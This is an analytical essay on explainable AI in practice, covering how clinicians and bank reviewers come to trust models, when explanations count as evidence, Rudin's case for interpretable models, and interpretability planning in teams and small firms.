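The first premise is too strong, because colleagues usually can't inspect a model's workings but can often check its outputs. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months following a Norwegian development team and the clinicians it worked with. This is one of the few recent studies to observe trust forming during development. The team's model estimated an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video, and the developers assumed that the clinicians would want a technical explanation of the model.

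When the developers asked the clinicians what they needed, the clinicians couldn't say. So the team began showing the clinicians predictions alone, after they had made their own treatment decisions, and noted their questions. For the second infant, the model predicted a risk of 1 per cent. A clinician who was slightly worried about the child asked whether she could see the information the model had used.

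The developers then built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second section of the video. Clinicians could replay a section with a high predicted risk and decide whether they agreed with the prediction. In one such section they noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

The most serious disagreement was over the eighth infant. The clinicians had judged the risk to be low, but the model then predicted a risk of 76 per cent. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" one of them said. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which went badly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

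One developer concluded that the output, not explainable AI, had convinced the clinicians. But the graph partly served as a local explanation, because it showed which parts of the video had high scores. It didn't show why they were high, and the clinicians used their own expertise to judge that. The developers felt responsible for the model's predictions, so they had wanted to know which patterns it used, and they had assumed that the clinicians wanted the same. A developer's confidence and a colleague's trust can therefore depend on quite different evidence.

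Sporsem and colleagues show how the clinicians came to trust the predictions, but don't show that this trust was justified. Nine out of ten infants in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so a model that predicted low risk for every infant would match good clinicians' assessments most of the time. The trial included only nine infants, and clinicians usually can't diagnose the condition confidently until a child is one or two years old.

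Colleagues often cannot check everything they need to know about a model from its outputs alone. Checking outputs works best when they can judge each case themselves. It works less well for a loan model, because nobody knows for months or years whether an applicant will repay. It can also miss unfair treatment that shows up only across many cases.

### When a colleague can check an explanation

The second premise depends on the colleague as well as the explanation. According to Jacovi and colleagues, a person gains trust from a model's reasoning only if they understand how the model really reasons and that reasoning matches their expectations of good reasoning. Someone with no medical training could follow every branch of a small decision tree for choosing a drug and still not know whether the branches were sensible.

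Post-hoc explanations may fail the first condition because they are approximations and may not explain a model accurately, as *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) cautions. They can also be unstable, and *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) warns that this can undermine a model's credibility when a bank has to validate it for regulators. Kaur and colleagues found that many practitioners misread the charts even when they are stable, and those practitioners' colleagues are unlikely to do better.

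The business analysts at DeepNetwork met part of the second condition, because they knew a lot about why customers left and could compare that knowledge with a list of features. But the list did not show whether greater use of the service raised or lowered the predicted risk of leaving, so a model that had the relationship backwards could have produced the same list.

### When passing the check is evidence

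An explanation that looks right is evidence for a model only if a faulty model would have been less likely to produce one. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that the model is sound after a pass = odds before × (chance that a sound model passes ÷ chance that a faulty model passes)

Suppose a colleague initially thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a model is sound, or odds of 4 to 1. Sound models pass the check 90 per cent of the time and faulty ones 30 per cent of the time. A pass triples the odds to 12 to 1, which raises the chance that the model is sound to about 92 per cent. A failure lowers it to about 36 per cent. But if faulty models also pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 80 per cent, even if the colleague finds it reassuring.

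In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a faulty model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then generated a deliberately misleading explanation that left out both and included features people expected, such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing this explanation than after seeing the model's actual rules.

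Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model's every prediction and still be misleading. Suppose that in a bank's records every applicant from a minority group rents and every other applicant owns a home. A model that refuses everyone in the minority group makes the same decisions as a rule that refuses renters. The rule would look like a perfect explanation, and a colleague who thought renting was a reasonable sign of risk would approve the model.

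The experiment shows that an explanation can hide a fault, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work. Most developers presumably don't try to deceive their colleagues, but they choose which charts to show and may have a deadline to meet. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes explanations as passing between people whose interests partly compete, and notes that managers and engineers use them to justify a system's outputs to others. A developer who tries three explanation methods and presents the result that makes the most sense has made it easier for colleagues to accept a faulty model, even without meaning to.

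Experts do catch real errors when they inspect models. *GAM Changer* (2021) gives the example of a GAM that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma, which contradicts what doctors know. A pattern like this can arise when patients with asthma receive more intensive care. The model would probably score well on past records, but using it to decide who needed care could be dangerous. A doctor could remove the effect by changing the model's score for asthma from −0.2 to zero. Wang and colleagues likewise show a temperature chart for their sepsis model that starts at 10°F. No living patient has that temperature, so anyone with medical training could see that some of the records were wrong.

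These successes support the argument, but they came under favourable conditions. A GAM's curves are the model itself, so there was no approximation to doubt. The errors were visible on the charts and contradicted something doctors firmly believed. They were also found when a model failed a check, and in the numerical example a failure changed the odds far more than a pass did. An expert's objection to an explanation therefore deserves more weight than their approval, particularly when they have seen only a few charts.

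### Better understanding can lower trust

If explanations make trust better founded, they should sometimes reduce it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested this in studies with 818 people who were not machine learning experts. Participants saw explanations of loan decisions, including SHAP and LIME charts, and answered questions about what the model had done, whether it was biased and how much they trusted it.

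When the models were biased, people who understood the charts better trusted the models less, mainly because they were more likely to notice the bias. Kaufman and colleagues then varied the charts and the models to find out what changed trust. They report the effects as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Making a model less biased raised trust (d = 0.44), as it should. But changing the chart so that people noticed less bias also raised trust (d ≈ 0.19), even though the model was just as biased.

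People's trust thus depended on both the model's quality and an unrelated design choice. The participants did not work with the people who built the models, and had no job or reputation at stake. Still, the result is a warning to teams that judge explanations by whether colleagues accept the model, because a chart that hides a fault would do better by that standard than one that reveals it.

An explanation therefore improves a colleague's trust only if it is accurate, the colleague can read it and knows enough to object, and an objection could stop or change the model. Organizations control the last condition. The analysts at DeepNetwork objected, but their objection changed nothing.

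### A risk officer who cannot read the charts

Suppose a developer at a bank shows a risk officer SHAP charts for a new loan model. The officer doesn't know what the bars measure, but approves the model because the presentation looks thorough and the developer has always seemed reliable.

If the developer had accidentally brought charts of a faulty model, the officer would have approved that one too. The content of the charts therefore did not affect the decision, and any trust the officer has in the model comes from trusting the developer and perhaps the bank's review process. Jacovi and colleagues call this gaining trust "by proxy", where an expert's opinion replaces the officer's own check. They point out that deciding which experts deserve such trust is a matter of trust between people, not trust in AI.

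The officer might answer that the charts show the developer has been careful. Some of Hong and colleagues' participants described this signal of diligence, and Bayes' rule applies to it too. Suppose the officer initially thinks the developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. SHAP charts take only a few lines of code, so perhaps 95 per cent of careful developers and 80 per cent of careless ones would produce them. Seeing the charts then raises the probability that the developer is careful from 50 to only 54 per cent. A written record of faults found and corrected takes more work. If 70 per cent of careful developers and only 10 per cent of careless ones keep one, seeing it would raise the probability from 50 to about 88 per cent.

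Relying on the developer can be reasonable, since nobody in a large organization can check everything. It would be reasonable if the officer knew how the developer's earlier models had turned out and the developer had a history of reporting problems before others found them. It would also help if someone who can read the charts, and whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch, had examined the model and could block it.

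The officer can also ask for evidence that requires no knowledge of SHAP. For example, the developer could take 2,000 past applicants who were not in the training data and whose predicted risk of default was about 5 per cent. If the predictions were accurate, roughly 100 of them would have defaulted. If 180 did, the officer can see that something is wrong.

US banking regulators have a similar division of labour in mind. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies state in their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that sound practice includes "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to change a model. The risk officer may have the independence and influence but lacks the expertise, so the bank would need someone else to provide it. The guidance treats interpretability measures as one possible way to assess a model's design, and also recommends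 comparing predictions with real outcomes and monitoring the model in use. Its principles are not enforceable and do not cover generative AI.

According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new guidance drops much of the earlier detail on reviewers' separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. Those arrangements gave an officer reasons to rely on a reviewer even if the officer could not repeat the review. Banks can keep them, but an officer now has more reason to ask whether their own bank has kept them.

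The officer should also record the approval accurately, for example as "The validation team examined this model, and I accept its report", so that later readers know who checked the model. If the record is "Approved by risk", readers may think there was a second check that never happened, and colleagues who rely on it will add another of the layers that the design manager warned about.

Some of the makers may now be AI agents. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes a developer's trust in an agent, one agent's reliance on another's output, and an organization's trust in the resulting system. It finds that agents in two multi-agent systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, passed work to one another with little checking of its meaning between stages. If agents like these prepared the loan data, the developer may be vouching for work that no person has examined. The officer's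 confidence in the developer then justifies approving the model only if the developer has reviewed that work or tested it thoroughly.

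## Whether interpretability is planned from the outset or added later

Developers who think about interpretability earlier have more options. By the time a reviewer sees a finished loan model, for example, its developer has already chosen the features and model type, and changing either means retraining. But planning for interpretability involves several decisions, and a team can make some without the others.

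### What a team can plan before training

A team building a loan model could plan for interpretability in four ways:

- Choosing understandable features. The team uses monthly income and the number of late payments, and avoids a rescaled combination of the two that has no everyday meaning.
- Choosing an inherently interpretable model. The team trains a GAM or a small decision tree, so that people can read the model itself.
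- Writing interpretability into the requirements. The team records who must be able to understand what, such as that loan officers must be able to tell applicants why the bank refused them.
- Involving domain experts. Before anyone trains a model, lending staff tell the team why people default and how the bank collects its records.

Decisions about features, model type and whether to give applicants reasons are largely independent. A neural network can use a dozen plain features, and a GAM can have a smooth curve for a feature that nobody outside the team understands. Experts may recommend a feature because it predicts well, even if it would baffle applicants. A requirement to give applicants reasons does not determine the type of model.

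Teams also do interpretability work after training, when they diagnose why a model behaves as it does, for example by using SHAP to investigate a wrong refusal. After deployment, they explain the model's outputs to the people who use them or are affected by them. A team may need both early planning and later work, since before training it can write a requirement to explain refusals, but it can only meet that requirement once the model has refused someone.

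### From choosing features to justifying decisions

Participants in Hong and colleagues' study described interpretability work at every stage of a project, including before any model existed. A lead data scientist in consulting described feature engineering as "the first step toward making interpretable models". Several data scientists considered how adding, dropping, rescaling or combining features would affect interpretability as well as accuracy.

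Participants in finance particularly valued business analysts' views at this stage. The principal data scientist in banking who had found LIME volatile began by asking the business client to describe, in their own words, what drove the outcome. He then went through the data dictionary, which defines each variable, and asked the client's team which variables were relevant. He considered it "absolutely vital" for efficiency to include experts from the start. Efficiency is a different aim from interpretability, so early meetings with experts don't prove that a team is planning for interpretability.

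In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors write a "model white paper" together before training. The white paper records what each feature means, how the team created it, and why using the features doesn't risk breaking the law. A data engineer at a major bank described having to convince a model risk officer that the team needed the model and that it would not cause bias. Designing the features with compliance staff made it easier to gain their trust when they later checked the model.

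Such a document can justify the choice of features, but not the behaviour of a model that hasn't been trained yet. The model may still infer an applicant's ethnicity from a combination of features that look harmless individually, such as postcode and shopping habits. Compliance staff would have to test the trained model to find out whether it does.

While building models, teams focus on validating them with test cases, feature rankings and comparisons between models. Experts often stay involved. The doctor who built hospital models described meetings about every three weeks to give feedback on the models.

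After deployment, teams trace faults, compare the model with possible replacements and justify its decisions. A participant whose model helped doctors choose procedures for lung cancer patients said the doctors almost always wanted its predictions explained. At banks, sales staff were often more curious than customers about why the model had refused a loan. They wanted to grant more loans, so they looked for explanations that would help them turn a refusal into an approval.

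When Hong and colleagues asked when interpretability problems arise, many participants said after release, because the world had changed since training or the model had made an error that people could not accept in a high-stakes decision. This is compatible with their accounts of early planning, because people may notice a problem long after the decision that caused it. For instance, a senior data scientist in healthcare learned that doctors always looked at five things. A list of the model's top ten features was not very useful to them if they couldn't act on those features. The team needed several discussions to work out what to show, and could have had some of them before training. But no discussion before training would have revealed a later change in the bank's software that corrupts income figures.

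The interviews therefore show that some teams plan for interpretability and that much work remains after they do. The interviews can't show whether teams that plan have fewer problems later, because Hong and colleagues did not compare them with teams that don't. Participants also lacked tools for planning. Several wanted to test how a choice of features would affect performance without building every version of the model.

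### How the audience changes during a project

Planning is hard partly because the people who need explanations change. For *Who needs to know what, when?* (2021), Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues interviewed 30 people at a large technology and consulting company in August and September 2019. All of them had worked on a project that analysed text and had explained to somebody else how such a system worked. The projects went through three stages.

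| Stage | Main audience | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Researchers and data scientists building the model | Why the model made its predictions, what it had learned and how versions differed |
| Proof of concept | The client's subject experts and legal staff | What data the model had learned from, roughly how it worked and whether it met privacy rules |
| Deployment | The client's users and business staff | Why an output was not what they expected, and what they could do about it |

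Some developers tried to prepare for later audiences. One researcher tried to work out what users might ask and whether the team had the technical means to answer. Another, who had helped build software that wrote job descriptions, expected users to ask how it had generated them.

At the proof-of-concept stage, the company showed clients a base model that it could adapt to their needs. In one medical project, the experts wanted to know about the public dataset behind the model so they could judge whether it would work on their own data. The researcher first showed them diagrams and equations. After a few weeks, the team switched to examples and a general description because the experts could not use the technical material.

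Once a system was in use, people mostly asked for explanations when something surprised them. Clients of a service that listed leading medical specialists, for example, wanted to know why names they expected were missing. People also wanted explanations to help them make business decisions. A data scientist said clients would ask whether they could change the feature named in an explanation and, if not, how knowing about it helped them. A bank, for instance, cannot change the number of dependants on a loan application.

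Some of these complaints come from decisions made before training. A product manager said that business users struggled with compound variables, which combine several others and may have no meaning in the business. The remedy is for the team to decide with experts, while preparing the data, which features belong together.

Developers who plan explanations early can also design them for the wrong reader. At one financial client, a machine learning specialist in the data science team looked after the model at first, but in later projects IT operations staff with little experience of AI did this job. A developer who had designed explanations for the specialist would have had to start again.

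Dhanorkar and colleagues did not interview any clients or end users, so the study describes those groups' needs only as the company's staff remembered them. Half of the 30 participants were researchers. The stages may also be more distinct in consulting than elsewhere, because the client often becomes involved after the company has built a base model. A bank that develops its own loan model, by contrast, can talk to its lending staff on the first day.

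### Interpretability as a requirement

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out and recording what a system must do. For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, about how they do this. Explainability came up as an important quality requirement, which one participant divided into explaining the model and explaining single predictions.

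Two of the four described choices made before or during training. A data scientist in finance often constrained models so that people could see how inputs related to outputs. The constraints lowered predictive power, but customers usually preferred the constrained models. A researcher tried to use as few features as possible, and would choose a smaller set if it performed about as well as a larger one.

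Vogelsang and Borg note that researchers had concentrated on how to explain models and neglected when an explanation is needed. They recommend that a requirements engineer ask users which decisions they need explained and write the answers into the specification. None of the four interviewees described doing this.

To be useful, an interpretability requirement has to be specific enough to test. For example, a team can check whether loan officers can name the two features that did most to raise a refused applicant's predicted risk, but "the model must be explainable" is too vague to check. The team can read the right answers directly from the curves of a generalised additive model (GAM), but with a black box it would also have to check that its explanation method identifies the right features.

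Some decisions can't be made at the outset. A data scientist in the car industry told Vogelsang and Borg that he might know he needed about 20 of 100 features, but couldn't tell which 20 until he had built the model. But data protection law required him to say in advance what data he would use. He asked for consent to use all 100, and the legal department then objected to the 80 he didn't need.

The same participant gave a good reason to involve experts early. In some projects, a client had used the data to monitor the staff who entered it, and the staff had entered whatever satisfied the incentive system. The resulting model seemed to perform well in development but was useless in practice. A GAM trained on such data would be just as flawed, even though its curves would be clear. Someone who knew how staff filled in the records might have warned the team.

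Practitioners do include explainability in their requirements. The international survey *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023) found it was one of their main concerns about quality, along with data quality and model reliability. But project leaders and data scientists did most of the requirements work, usually documenting it in notebooks, and respondents complained of unclear goals and low customer engagement. The people who will need an explanation may therefore have little say in what it should contain. Habiba and colleagues found no standard practice for handling explainability requirements.

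### How many people use interpretable models

In the survey that Moshkovitz and colleagues published in July 2026, 18 of the 43 respondents had used an inherently interpretable model in the recent project they described. Nine of these 18 had used only interpretable models, and the other nine had used post-hoc methods as well. The remaining 25 respondents had used only post-hoc methods.

These figures are a poor guide to how common interpretable models are in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues required direct experience with explainability methods but gave no other details about recruitment, and they acknowledge possible selection bias. Twenty-nine of the respondents worked in academia and only nine in industry. The researchers also did not ask when people chose their model, so some of the 18 may have switched to an interpretable one late in the project.

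The nine who used only interpretable models were more positive about the results.

| Response | Only interpretable models (9 people) | Post-hoc methods (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The method helped significantly | 7 (78%) | 15 (44%) |
| Chose the method because rigorous research supported it | 6 (67%) | 10 (29%) |
| Explanations were meant for experts outside machine learning | 7 (78%) | 17 (50%) |
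| Evaluated explanations with a user study | 3 (33%) | 4 (12%) |
| Did not know how to check the quality of explanations | 3 (33%) | 15 (44%) |
| Lacked the computing resources or data needed | 0 | 10 (29%) |

With only nine people in one group, even the gap in the first row could easily be due to chance. The groups may also have worked on different problems, and people probably choose interpretable models more often when a simple model works well. Three of the nine still did not know how to check an explanation's quality. An interpretable model's explanation is faithful by design, but the developer still has to find out whether it makes sense to the reader. One of the researchers, Cynthia Rudin, is a prominent advocate of interpretable models.

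### Rudin's argument for starting with interpretable models

Rudin set out the case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The argument concerns decisions that can seriously harm people, such as those about bail, medical treatment or credit. It has six premises and a conclusion:

1. An interpretable model can often match a black box's accuracy, especially on structured data with meaningful features.
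2. A post-hoc explanation is never completely faithful to the black box.
3. Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
4. People often have to combine a prediction with information the model lacks, which is hard to do with a black box.
5. A black box with a separate explanation makes the decision process more complicated and so invites human error.
6. In high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building an interpretable one.
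7. Developers should therefore use interpretable models for such decisions, unless only a black box performs well enough.

Rudin argues that an explanation of a true black box can't be completely faithful to it. If it reproduced everything the black box computed, it would be an interpretable model with the same outputs, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

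This proof applies to explanations meant to replace the whole model, but some explanations have a narrower purpose. A counterfactual explanation states a change that would reverse a decision, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt". A developer can check it by making that change and running the model again. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that counterfactuals are true of the model's predictions even though a separate method produces them. They are still incomplete, so Rudin's objection about missing information applies to them.

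A heatmap also shows which part of an image the network used, but not what the network did with it. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky with two almost identical heatmaps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

Rudin's example of the problem of combining information is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know it is missing. If judges could see the formula, they would at least know what to add.

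COMPAS is also prone to human error because it requires more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. But this risk comes from the number of inputs, so it would be just as high for a linear model with 130 features and much lower for a neural network with five.

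Rudin concedes that interpretable models can be harder to build. They may need more computing, experts to say what would count as interpretable in their field, and analysts with training that many organizations lack. CORELS, a method for building short lists of if-then rules, shows where the computing goes. It looks for the list that minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

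where λ is the price of each rule. If λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 training examples, an extra rule has to correct at least ten mistakes to earn its place. The formula is simple, but the number of possible lists is enormous. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to avoid checking them all, and found the best list for a dataset of Florida defendants in under a minute.

### The dispute about accuracy

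The resulting list has three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Florida data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence that simple models can match complex ones. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

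Rudin's experience with New York's electricity grid is better evidence. When the team tried different algorithms on a fixed dataset to predict failures, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Because the team could interpret the results, it corrected the data and some false assumptions, which improved performance far more. Comparisons on fixed datasets can't show this benefit. Rudin also cites a 2018 competition to explain black-box predictions of credit default, in which interpretable models performed just as well.

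Rudin offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one for a dataset. When data are limited, this set may be large and varied, which makes it likely to include a model that people can understand. Rudin suspects that large sets are common but does not prove it, and an interpretable model in the set may be hard to find.

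A recent medical comparison fits this account. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an Explainable Boosting Machine, the type of GAM in InterpretML, on 88,413 people. It scored 0.843, and four black-box models scored between 0.843 and 0.844. One of the four was a tabular foundation model, which is trained in advance on many tables so that it can make predictions for a new one. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with the GAM's, so models of similar accuracy ranked people quite differently, as the Rashomon argument requires.

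Simple models compare less well on other datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable and compares it with standard methods. The table shows results for four of the paper's seven datasets, scored on a measure where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost (black box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
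| SB | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| CO | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| GE | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |

On the first dataset, a developer would lose very little performance by using logistic regression, a type of linear model. On the last, both traditional interpretable models did much worse than XGBoost. XNNTab did almost as well as XGBoost, but calling it interpretable means accepting its designers' view of what that means. The comparison didn't include a GAM.

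Black-box models have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that some neural networks, and foundation models on small datasets, matched or outperformed boosted trees such as XGBoost. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes tabular foundation models as opaque but often more accurate than older methods.

Researchers are trying to make these newer models easier to inspect. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the model's last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified models performed about as well as the originals on 55 datasets. A loan officer could see which past applicants counted most towards a prediction, but not why the model's earlier layers represented them as similar to the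 new applicant.

It is also unclear how much an interpretable model helps people understand it. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises two earlier studies. One found that interpretable models were slightly less accurate on 16 classification tasks in drug research. The other, on public policy, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

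The evidence supports Rudin's claim that interpretability doesn't always reduce accuracy, but developers can't assume that it won't on their own problem. They have to measure the difference, and they have little to guide them to a promising model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) observes that most large comparisons have focused on general-purpose methods and neglected interpretable ones.

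This affects which of Rudin's two policy proposals is more practical. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version that requires the organization to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that few black boxes would then remain in use. This is close to impossible to prove, because a search that finds no such model may have missed one. The weaker proposal would require organizations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A team can do that in every project, and a reviewer can then judge whether the difference in accuracy justifies a black box.

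### Needs that appear only in use

Another reply to Rudin is that developers can't know in advance what people will need to understand, even if they choose an interpretable model. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, clients asked for explanations when an output surprised them, and no developer could list every surprise beforehand.

Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Large decision trees are hard to follow, and even small ones can mislead. Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people tended to assume that the feature at the top of a tree was the most important, which is not always true. Interpretable models may therefore need further processing after training to produce explanations that suit a particular reader.

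Starting with an interpretable model can still be useful. According to Sokol and Vogt, an explanation taken directly from a transparent model's structure is guaranteed to be true to the model, even if a separate algorithm extracts it later. Suppose a bank's decision tree refuses anyone with debts above $20,000 and otherwise accepts people with no late payments. An applicant with $21,000 of debt and no late payments asks what would have changed the decision. The bank can read the correct answer, $1,000 less debt, from two neighbouring branches, even if it didn't foresee the question.

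The need to explain decisions after deployment is therefore partly a reason to plan for interpretability from the outset. Rudin's argument is weaker when engineers are tracing faults outside the model. A readable model may help them notice that a feature is behaving oddly, but they still have to search the surrounding software for the cause.

### Models obtained from others

Rudin's advice is also harder to follow for organizations that don't build their own models. Suppose a hospital licenses a diagnostic model and can only send it scans and receive results. Sokol and Vogt note that only post-hoc explanation works with such a system, although they consider it unsuitable for high-stakes fields such as medicine. The hospital can't solve this by changing how its own developers work.

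The hospital could plan for interpretability from the outset by refusing to buy a secret model, or by writing into the contract what its doctors must be able to understand. Suppliers have a commercial reason to resist. A data scientist told Dhanorkar and colleagues that developers had to give clients information "without revealing too much" about how a model worked. Rudin regards profits from secret models as the one obstacle that only policy can remove. One suggestion is to pay developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then release it to the public. Rudin acknowledges, however, that banning black boxes too broadly could discourage companies from taking part.

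This solution assumes that somebody could build an interpretable model for the task. That is plausible for credit scoring, but pretrained language models have no known interpretable equivalent.

### Expert-chosen features in a black box

Suppose a team spends a month with lending staff choosing 12 features that everyone understands, then trains a neural network on them. The team has planned for understandable features and expert involvement, but not for an interpretable model.

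The early work is useful. The experts may have caught misleading records, and a SHAP chart of "late payments in the past year" is easier to discuss than one of an unnamed ratio. But understanding the 12 inputs doesn't show the team how the network combines them. For example, a high income might count in favour of most applicants but against those who have recently moved house. The team wouldn't have planned for this pattern or guarded against it, and could discover it only by investigating the trained model.

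This team did not consider interpretability when it chose its model, but it may have done so when it prepared its data. That depends on why it consulted the lending staff. If it did so only to improve accuracy, the understandable features were a lucky side effect. A white paper written at the time, like those Hong and colleagues heard about, would help settle the question.

### A GAM after a failed review

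Another team trains a black box, and the bank's reviewers reject it because nobody can explain its decisions. The team then trains a GAM, which passes. Interpretability came late in the project, but it determined which type of model the team trained second. It was therefore a design-time concern for the GAM but not for the black box.

The late start may still make the model harder to interpret. If the team reuses features that it engineered for the black box, the GAM will have precise curves for quantities that loan officers don't recognize. The curves may also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that GAMs that include pairs of features often learn such irregular shapes that practitioners can't check them against what they know. With 12 features, there are 66 possible pairs to inspect. Koike's alternative restricts each pair to a simple shape and comes close to the accuracy of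 GAMs with unrestricted pairs. A team that plans to have experts read its model could impose such limits from the beginning.

A team that trains a black box before a GAM may still have planned for interpretability from the outset. Rudin accepts that black boxes can be useful early on for finding out how accurate a model could be. A team could therefore train one as a benchmark while always intending to deploy a GAM. Its models would come in the same order as those of the team whose black box failed review, so the order alone isn't enough to classify a project.

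Which model the team deploys also matters. If the team fits the GAM to the black box's predictions and shows the curves to the reviewers, but keeps using the black box to make decisions about applicants, the GAM is only a post-hoc explanation, and the reviewers are not seeing the model that makes the decisions.

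## How risk, regulation and resources shape interpretability work

Teams that know the same methods do very different amounts of interpretability work. The amount depends largely on how much harm they think a model could do, who can demand an explanation, and what resources it would take to provide one. A bank's reviewers, for example, can force a team to replace a black-box model, but many teams have no reviewers, and some also have no legal department.

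### Black boxes in smaller organizations

Most studies of practitioners recruit from large technology companies or universities. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people who worked elsewhere. Twelve were at startups, two at publicly listed companies, and the others at a small property company, a city government and a venture capital firm. The interviews lasted about an hour and covered how people launched, tested and updated their models, as well as bias and data protection law.

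Many interviewees were not worried about black-box models, particularly when they saw little potential for harm. A product executive at a shopping startup didn't "mind the unknown of black box" unless it caused harm. A data engineer at a larger shopping company was also largely unconcerned, but thought nobody should write a model without knowing how to tell when it goes wrong.

These judgements can understate the risk. The chief operating officer of a medical diagnostics startup considered explanations unnecessary because the product only supported a human's diagnosis. The executive considered undetected failures "low risk" because a bad outcome meant a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth argue that the patient might disagree. They also cite research showing that people tend to defer to a model even when they would do better alone, so a human in the loop is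 a weaker safeguard than the executive assumed. Even a clothing recommender can do harm if it consistently ranks minority-owned brands lower.

Perceived risk can lead a company to keep a model out of a decision instead of doing more interpretability work. The chief technology officer of a property startup was happy to automate quality checks but wanted people to keep valuing homes, because a home is worth whatever somebody pays for it. Explaining the model's valuations would not have changed that.

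Two interviewees found that standard interpretability methods did little for their users. A senior data scientist at a pet diagnostics company used LIME and feature importance internally, but they did not help the company's users. A consulting firm used Shapley values to increase customers' trust, but it had to design a separate interface for each type of data, and customers still did not know how to interpret the values.

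### Probing as a substitute for explanation

A developer can probe a model by choosing inputs and studying the outputs, instead of using an explanation method. Five interviewees said such examples gave them enough insight into a model's behaviour. Hopkins and Booth report that experimentation, together with rigorous documentation and version control (recording each version of the data, code and model), eased people's worries about black boxes.

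The shopping startup began probing its recommender more strictly after the team adjusted it to maximise clicks and it started recommending fuzzy pictures and "weird" content. The model was doing what the team had asked, but maximising clicks was the wrong objective. A SHAP chart would have shown which features predicted clicks, but looking at the recommendations was enough to see that they were useless to shoppers.

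Like LIME and SHAP, probing runs the model on altered inputs, but a developer who probes chooses the inputs and reads the outputs directly. For example, a developer could submit the same loan application with debts of $10,000, $15,000 and $20,000 and see how the predicted risk changes. This leaves less to misread, because the developer doesn't have to interpret an attribution score.

Probing is limited because it tests only a small fraction of a model's possible inputs. A loan model with 12 features that each take five values has 5¹², or about 244 million, possible inputs. A developer who tries 1,000 of them has seen about one in 244,000. If a high income counts against applicants who have recently moved house, the developer will find this only by varying income and length of residence together, and needs some reason to suspect a connection before doing so.

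Results also go out of date when the model changes. A startup that analysed videos of dogs retrained its model on all its data whenever it collected more, and performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. A team that retrains this way needs to keep its probes and rerun them on each version. For example, if more debt raised the predicted risk in the last version but lowers it in the new one, the team can compare the two versions' data and code.

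Few of the companies could do this reliably. Only four kept extensive versions of their models, and one could afford the storage only because Google had given it cloud credits. Of the five people who found examples sufficient, only two worked at companies with extensive versioning. These were the two publicly listed companies, which had the most resources. Only the city government's analyst described deliberately trying to write down what staff learned about their data. Most of the people who relied on probing therefore seem to have lacked the records that would make it dependable.

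Hopkins and Booth did not test whether people who probe find more faults. The 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues gives probing some indirect support, because participants without ready-made charts wrote more code and answered more questions correctly. But probing does not meet every need. The data scientist in pet diagnostics, one of the five who found examples useful, still wanted explanations to help users judge how far to trust a prediction.

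### Recruitment, stakes and budget

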